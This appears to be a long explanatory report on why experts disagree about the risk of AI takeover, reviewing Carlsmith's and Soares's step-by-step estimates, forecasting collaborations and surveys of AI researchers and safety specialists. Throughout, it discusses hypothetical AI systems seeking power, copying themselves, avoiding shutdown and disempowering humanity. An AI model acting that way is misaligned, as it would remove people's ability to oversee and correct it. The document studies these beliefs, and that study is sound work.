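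People who expect similarly fast AI progress can still disagree about whether AI will take over. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI and the company Conjecture, describes people who think superintelligence could arrive within years and would let whoever builds it first dominate the world. These people largely agree about speed with those who expect humanity to lose control, but are more confident that the builders can keep control. Others expect slower progress and no such upheaval. The paper calls the view that humanity will lose control the "extinction doctrine", which makes some of its holders sound more extreme than they are, because the view includes outcomes in which people survive.

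Finally, worried people disagree about whether institutions would react. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination and cites climate change, but he notes that countries have held back from human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Soares suspects that he and Carlsmith disagree about how competent civilisation is in general, and especially about whether it reacts sensibly when the stakes are high.

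Governments may also be unaware of the developments they need to respond to. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected public release. Interviewees were split over whether regulators should set "red lines" (limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments), but almost all favoured more transparency.

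These disagreements are connected, so a single belief can raise an estimate in several ways. Someone who expects a sudden jump in capabilities will usually also expect fewer warnings and a weaker response, because everyone would have less time.

### Six steps to disaster, or six to survival

One way to turn such beliefs into a number is to break the path to disaster into steps. Suppose there are six, and each has a 65 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. If disaster requires all six, its probability is

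0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.075

or about 7.5 per cent. Now suppose that survival requires six things to go right, again with a 65 per cent chance each. The chance of survival is then 7.5 per cent, and the chance of disaster is 92.5 per cent. A forecaster would have said "65 per cent" six times in both cases and sounded equally unsure each time.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model of catastrophe conjunctive if several conditions must all hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. It classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive. The 92.5 per cent comes from a disjunctive model, in which survival requires six successes and any single failure is enough for disaster.

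Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. For each of the argument's six steps, the table gives his 2021 estimate and Soares's off-the-cuff figure. Each figure assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
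| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
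| All six | About 5% | About 69% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. His breakdown has been influential, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) examines a closely related set of claims.

Soares used Carlsmith's own steps and still reached 69 per cent, so the structure of the argument cannot explain the whole gap between the two columns. Much of the gap comes from two rows, on how hard safe systems are to build and whether the damage grows into disempowerment. Replacing Carlsmith's figures for those two steps with Soares's raises Carlsmith's result from 5 per cent to about 27.

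Soares objects that splitting the question into many steps and multiplying their probabilities lowers the final estimate. Forecasters who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near a half, and six halves multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.5 per cent, whatever the subject. With three steps, the same habit gives 12.5 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Soares worries that it largely explains Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent.

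He also thinks people fail to raise their estimates enough as they work down such a list. If the world has already taken several steps towards disaster, whatever caused them probably makes the next step more likely too. If each of six steps has a 65 per cent chance, the combined chance is 7.5 per cent, but if every step after the first has a 90 per cent chance, it is 38 per cent.

Soares wants forecasters to write an equally demanding list of conditions for survival. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that is competent and takes the problem seriously. Chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent sound fairly generous, but together they leave only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. He offered these figures only as an illustration. His book with Yudkowsky makes a similar argument. If one uncontrolled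 superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, survival requires every developer either to refrain from building one or to control it.

Carlsmith objects that survival may not need everything on the list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity still had a 30 per cent chance of surviving when something on the list went wrong, its overall chance would be about 46 per cent, roughly double the figure in Soares's example.

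Carlsmith also argues that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Soares agrees that such cases exist, but thinks that with AI, survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen. Carlsmith concedes that his total is a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false, but he would add only a percentage point or two for this.

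It seems sensible to fill in both lists. Someone who gets a 7.5 per cent risk from one and 92.5 per cent from the other has contradictory beliefs and must have at least one step wrong. Carlsmith partly did this by restating his argument in terms of survival and keeping his probabilities consistent. But Soares pointed out that any one success was enough for survival in the restated version, so the format now raised the estimated chance of survival.

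### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, talking should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*).

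The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and the other two were AI experts. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change each side's estimate as much as possible and would usually be known by 2030.

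Catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
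| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The gap narrowed very little, and argument may not have been the cause. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

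Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that participants were careless, ill-qualified or unable to understand each other. Every participant put in at least 25 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would on average have narrowed the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic at 1 per cent who would rise to about 3.4 per cent after a worrying answer, still far from the concerned group, and fall to 0.4 per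 cent after a reassuring one.

The groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics were most interested in lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often discussed, were not a strong crux for either group.

Long-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but the sceptics expected humans to remain the main force in the world for about 400 years longer than the worried group did. The groups differed over when AI would become far more capable than people in all relevant domains, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of severe harm over the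 next thousand years were close. Some of that agreement presumably comes from the broader definition of harm, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the dispute was often connected to deeper differences in worldview. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with several steps are useful for forecasting at all, so a better version of either Carlsmith's or Soares's argument would probably not change their views much.

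The study involved 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how common either view is. Its definition of catastrophe also excludes AI takeovers that most people survive. Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would probably not cause extinction, said the study's focus on extinction might be misleading.

Failing to agree is also fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

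More surprisingly, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Each person's estimate therefore depends partly on what their peers think, though Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat a change in their peers' views as a sign of important new evidence rather than simply defer to friends.

The practical disagreement is probably smaller than the gap between the estimates implies. Many sceptics found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. One thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

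The collaboration followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the institute published in July 2023. The tournament, now mostly of historical interest, found large disagreements between domain experts and generalist forecasters. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference entry, neither group substantially changed the other's long-term estimates, and a follow-up in September 2025 found that both had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved.

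If that is accurate, it is evidence against the assumption that AI will improve slowly. It is much weaker evidence that the concerned group is right about catastrophe, because the experts also underestimated progress, and the sceptics in the later study already expected very capable AI this century.

### Does knowledge produce worry?

Another possible explanation is that many sceptics don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he contacted. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of whom he reached through the fellowship programme that funded his work.

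Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they think researchers have good reason to worry about catastrophe.

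These clusters of beliefs don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. About 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a coherent moderate position.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Field asked, for instance, about "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. Respondents familiar with the term were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

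Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of respondents knew the term, so the 15 per cent is only about four people.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, showing people the arguments should make them more worried. He tested this by randomly giving respondents one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided discussing extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect. The test was weak because the passages took less than five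 minutes to read and only 87 people got that far.

The forecasters' collaboration was a much harder test. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, could explain the other side's arguments, and finished with an estimate of 0.12 per cent. They were recruited because they were sceptical, so others might respond differently. But the result shows that someone can know the case for worry very well and remain unconvinced.

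Worry could also lead people to learn the concepts. Safety researchers use these terms at work, and many presumably chose that work because they were already worried. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. In a sample of 111, about ten people with such distinctive views and specialised knowledge could produce much of a weak correlation.

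Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a critic could use the same survey to argue that people worry because they know too little about how AI works.

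A person's social circle may affect both how much they worry about AI takeover and what they know about it. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that the same is true of him. He tried to allow for this in his estimate but found it difficult.

The evidence fits the second reading a little better, at least for people who already have a settled view. Both could be true, since someone who becomes slightly worried may read more and become more worried as a result. Field surveyed people only once, often long after they had chosen a specialism. A study that followed students from before they first met the arguments would better show which comes first.

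## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Large surveys of published AI researchers give a better idea of how common worry is than the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest-running series, with four rounds since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The newest round of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered it. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, so its description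 of this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time can't be right.

The most quoted question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each respondent saw one of three versions, one of which set a time limit of 100 years. On the general version, which had no time limit, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

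These estimates cover more than AI takeover, since they would also include extinction through human misuse of AI. A takeover that people survived would count only if the respondent thought it was comparably bad to extinction.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions, so the last two rounds are easy to compare.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
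| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Would prefer slower progress | About 35% | 34% |
| Would prefer much slower progress | 5% | 9% |

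The median doubled, but this exaggerates how far opinion moved, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People answer such questions in round numbers, so when about half the answers are at 10 per cent or above, a small shift can move the median straight from 5 to 10. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least 10 per cent in 2023.

AI Impacts also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a slower pace, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one. The split was almost the same in 2023, but The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that three times as many respondents wanted "much faster" progress that year as wanted "much slower" progress. The "much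 slower" group had nearly doubled by 2024.

If 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent risk and only 34 per cent want slower progress, then at least about a sixth see such a risk but don't want to slow down. They may expect large benefits from AI, or doubt that delay would make it safer. For the question about speed, respondents also had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. The question therefore leaves out the main issue in the real debate, which is whether to slow down when rivals might not. There was more agreement on AI safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

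The respondents gave these answers well before the events of 2026 that led Christiano and Lifland to revise their views, and nobody has published a comparable survey since. The sample probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

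Suppose ten researchers give the answers 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median, the midpoint of the ordered answers, is 10, and the mean is 18.4. If the person who said 80 drops out, the mean falls to 11.6 and the median stays at 10. One very worried person can raise the mean much more than any calm person can lower it, because nobody can answer below zero.

The real answers have a similar shape. In 2023 they ran all the way from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with the answers of 241 AI models to the same question. (The models' answers are no independent check on the researchers', since models learn from what people write.)

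A rough calculation from the published shares for 2024 shows how much the most worried respondents raise the mean. Suppose the 49 per cent of respondents who answered below 10 per cent gave 3 per cent on average, and the 25 per cent who answered between 10 and 25 per cent gave 14 per cent on average. For the overall mean to be 18.2 per cent, the remaining 26 per cent of respondents would have to average about 51 per cent, and their answers would account for nearly three-quarters of the mean. The headline "AI researchers put the risk at 18 per cent" therefore doesn't describe the typical respondent, since about half were fairly relaxed and about a quarter were very worried.

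The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who trusted every respondent equally should adopt the mean as their own estimate. But few people would trust everyone equally, and the mean gives a number somebody typed after five seconds as much weight as one somebody spent years on.

Medians can also mislead, by understating strong minority views, both optimistic and pessimistic. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, and a median of 10 and a mean of 23 for "extremely good" ones. Because the medians understate these minority views, the five of them add up to only 75, while the five means add up to 100.

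### The dispute over framing

That five-way question also gives some support to critics who think the wording of the surveys inflates the risk. When respondents had to divide 100 per cent among the five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes 9 per cent on average. When AI Impacts asked only about extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If anything, the first figure should be higher, because that question assumes that extremely capable machines exist. Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, but people also tend to give an outcome a higher probability when it is the only one they are asked about. The median was 5 per cent for both questions, so it seems less sensitive than the mean to how the question is asked.

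Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. To answer some of them, respondents must assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent present problems.

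Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Her team also tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and it asks about outcomes like extinction in four different ways. The median answer to each version was 5 or 10 per cent in 2023.

The agreement among the four questions is a decent reply to the charge that one loaded question produced the result. It answers Dietterich less well, because all four questions mention extinction, so their agreement can't show how researchers would respond to a survey that didn't mention it.

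AI Impacts also reports a much larger framing effect in its surveys. In 2024 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. A 56-year shift from a change in wording is a reason not to make much of the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

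Van Erven's point about mechanisms seems less damaging, since someone can reasonably think a technology is dangerous without knowing how the disaster would unfold. But the omission makes the answers hard to use, because nobody can tell how much of the 10 per cent comes from takeover and how much from war or engineered disease.

Grace also considers whether people unused to probabilities say "5 per cent" when they mean something like one in ten thousand. Some respondents probably do, and this could affect the median of 5 per cent, but it can hardly explain the quarter of respondents who said 25 per cent or more.

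Grace says such guesses are rough and that people shouldn't act on the exact numbers. She thinks they are still worth collecting because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The surveys show that the claim is false, and most of the objections to their wording don't affect this modest conclusion.

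### An open question gets a different answer

Surveys can avoid putting extinction into people's heads by asking an open question about what worries them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that took this approach. In June and July 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

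Only 3 per cent of the answers were about existential risk, and more researchers named hype about AI than extinction. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the loss of jobs (7.1 per cent).

This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey because the two surveys asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their single greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction some day, and is nearly certain that AI will spread lies this year, can truthfully answer "misinformation" to the first question and "10 per cent" to the second.

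AI Impacts' own respondents showed the same pattern in 2024. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals, a worry close to takeover, even though respondents could choose as many worries as they liked.

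The format of the open question also keeps every figure low, because researchers may worry about risks they didn't mention. Only 3 per cent mentioned extinction, but only 10.6 per cent mentioned criminals and hostile states using AI, and it is implausible that everyone else was unworried about that. Some fears of takeover will also have been counted in a separate category, "alignment and control", which had 4 per cent. The two categories together come to at most about 7 per cent, and less if some answers fell into both.

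Researchers can be optimistic overall and still see a serious risk. In the London survey, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

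These answers are still in some tension, because a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies or loses control of the future would outweigh almost anything else on the list if respondents fully believed it. Perhaps many of them expect the danger to come long after their own careers, or perhaps they rarely think about the subject and gave a number only because AI Impacts asked for one. The 10 per cent is probably best treated as a loosely held opinion in any case, and the second explanation would be another reason to do so.

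O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their question can't establish that, because it didn't let respondents say how likely they thought superintelligence was. It does show that very few AI researchers consider existential risk their chief concern, though news coverage in 2026 could easily give the opposite impression.

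### Who answers

Most people invited to each survey did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed come to 4.3 per cent of the invitations. AI Impacts uses roughly that figure when it compares the London survey unfavourably with its own 15 per cent in 2023. It also criticises the London team for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. But AI Impacts' own response rate fell to 10 per cent in 2024, and it set aside 23 per cent of the replies, with good reason, because they came from people it hadn't meant to invite.

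A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer resemble the people who don't. The danger is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who answer are not typical of the group. An event at Harvard University shows how large one can be. The organisers gave the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the 2023 researchers' mean, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. (The organisers also asked about "unimpeded" development and did so more than two years later, so selection explains only part of the gap.)

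To guard against this, AI Impacts writes to every author it can find, pays participants (about $50 each in 2023), and describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. In 2023, 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, which is evidence against critics' suggestion that unworried researchers give up in annoyance once they see the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned, the medians would still have been 5 per cent.

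Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They have no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, and their median in 2023 was also 5 per cent. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so safety specialists, who tend to worry more, cannot have made up more than about a tenth of the sample.

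None of this shows what the 85 or 90 per cent who didn't respond think. Grace knows of a few researchers who refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be as many as a tenth of those who don't respond, but she doubts that figure. She also found that women were about a third less likely to respond than the average invitee, and that those who did respond expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so having fewer of them in the sample lowers the overall estimate.

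Only a strong selection effect could overturn the 2024 finding. If a quarter of everyone invited, rather than half, would put the risk at 10 per cent or more, they would have had to reply three times as often as everyone else to make up half of the respondents, at 20 per cent against about 7. That is a large difference for an invitation that doesn't mention risk, though some people will have recognised the survey. A milder effect, enough to turn a true 40 per cent into 51, seems entirely possible, because the worried would need to reply only about one and a half times as often.

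*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may also be biased in the other direction, by including too many people who are optimistic about the field. Someone who thinks AI is likely to end in disaster may well choose another career, and a higher response rate would not correct for that.

About 760 published AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, even if everyone who ignored the 2024 survey invitation thinks it is nil. That is enough to show that the worry isn't confined to a few eccentrics. It remains uncertain how close the true share of researchers who hold this view is to half.

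Media polls of 50 or 100 researchers can show very little, since even a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and found 39 per cent in favour of slowing the most advanced AI. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and that the highest risk estimates, from 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors at a single university.

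### Counting deaths instead of takeovers

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, asks them for specific forecasts, and later checks how accurate they were. In spring 2026, the panel estimated a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

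The panel's 10 per cent and AI Impacts' 10 per cent refer to different events. The panel's question covers misuse, such as a pandemic that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help, if it kills at least a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people). It excludes any takeover that kills fewer people. So the panel's figure could be higher or lower than the risk of takeover, depending on which of these cases someone thinks more likely.

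The panel's question also has a deadline, unlike AI Impacts' general question, and is conditional on the speed of progress. Averaging the estimates for slow and rapid progress, and ignoring everything in between, gives 6 per cent overall.

Members of the panel disagree about how fast AI will progress. In the same spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On this measure, the superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in the 2023 study, expect faster progress than the experts.

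*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows most clearly how much the threshold matters, because it set a far lower one. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. This is less alarming than it sounds beside the results from AI Impacts and the forecasting panel, because the examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses on that scale. With practical countermeasures in place, the experts put only five risks above 10 per cent. Those included inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, neither of which requires an AI system to escape human control.

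## How worried are AI safety researchers and the online communities around them?

Specialists in existential risk are more worried than AI researchers in general, but most are far from certain of disaster. In the best recent survey of these specialists, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25 per cent. Surveys of this group are much smaller than those of AI researchers, and nearly all the respondents joined the field because they were already worried.

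### The February 2026 summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. A quarter of respondents gave 14 per cent or less, a quarter gave 50 per cent or more, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The most common answers were in the twenties, but there was a second cluster from 50 per cent upwards, and nine people gave 70 per cent or more. Without those nine, the mean would have been between 23 and 28 per cent.

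People at the summit did not share a single "AI safety view". Nobody who shared their answer was as certain as Yampolskiy or as relaxed as many AI researchers. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment below 10 per cent, while fewer than a quarter of the summit's respondents could have given an answer that low.

The 25 per cent from the summit is not an estimate of AI takeover, because the question doesn't mention AI and also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

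Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded any future in which humanity deliberately hands power to successors that keep many of its values. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

The organisers also asked when there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. About 22 per cent of respondents thought AGI at least as likely as not by 2030, and 73 per cent by 2035. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences in expected timing account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the risk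 estimates.

The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and the answers surprised them. Takeover by misaligned AI, the main worry of most people in this field, scored −0.14, a very slight lean equivalent to about eight more people answering "less" than "more". Takeover by *humans* using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were near the top.

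These people may still worry a lot about misaligned AI. The question was about additional resources, and someone can think a problem is the most dangerous one but already gets a larger share of the effort than the others. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the results, suspected that some people had assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark something down to be consistent. The negative score also came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

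### Who was missing from the summit

Kulveit objected mainly to the guest list. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one social and intellectual circle, which he identified by two of its offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Before answering a survey about priorities, attendees could read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, and several of the memos argued for more attention to human takeover. He objected to presenting the survey results as the beliefs of "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety, and guessed that the invitees represent perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject.

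An organiser replied that it was fair to select for concern about existential risk at a meeting on that subject. The organisers had recommended some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and this organiser thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser's main impression from the survey was that views varied widely.

Another commenter thought this missed the point, because several groups that care about existential risk don't belong to Kulveit's circle. The commenter named five:

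- the group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work
- supporters of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, among whom the commenter counted Kulveit
- a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing ahead

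An attendee thought that roughly two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The commenter suggested that a better test would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each group, such as Yudkowsky himself, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

The criticism about memos matters mostly for the questions on resources, since memos about authoritarian states seem unlikely to change someone's estimate of extinction risk much. The guest list matters for the risk estimates too, but the direction isn't obvious, because more people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI would presumably have raised the average and more academics would have lowered it. Including all of them would probably have widened the range of estimates more than it moved the middle, so the survey probably understates how much worried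 people disagree.

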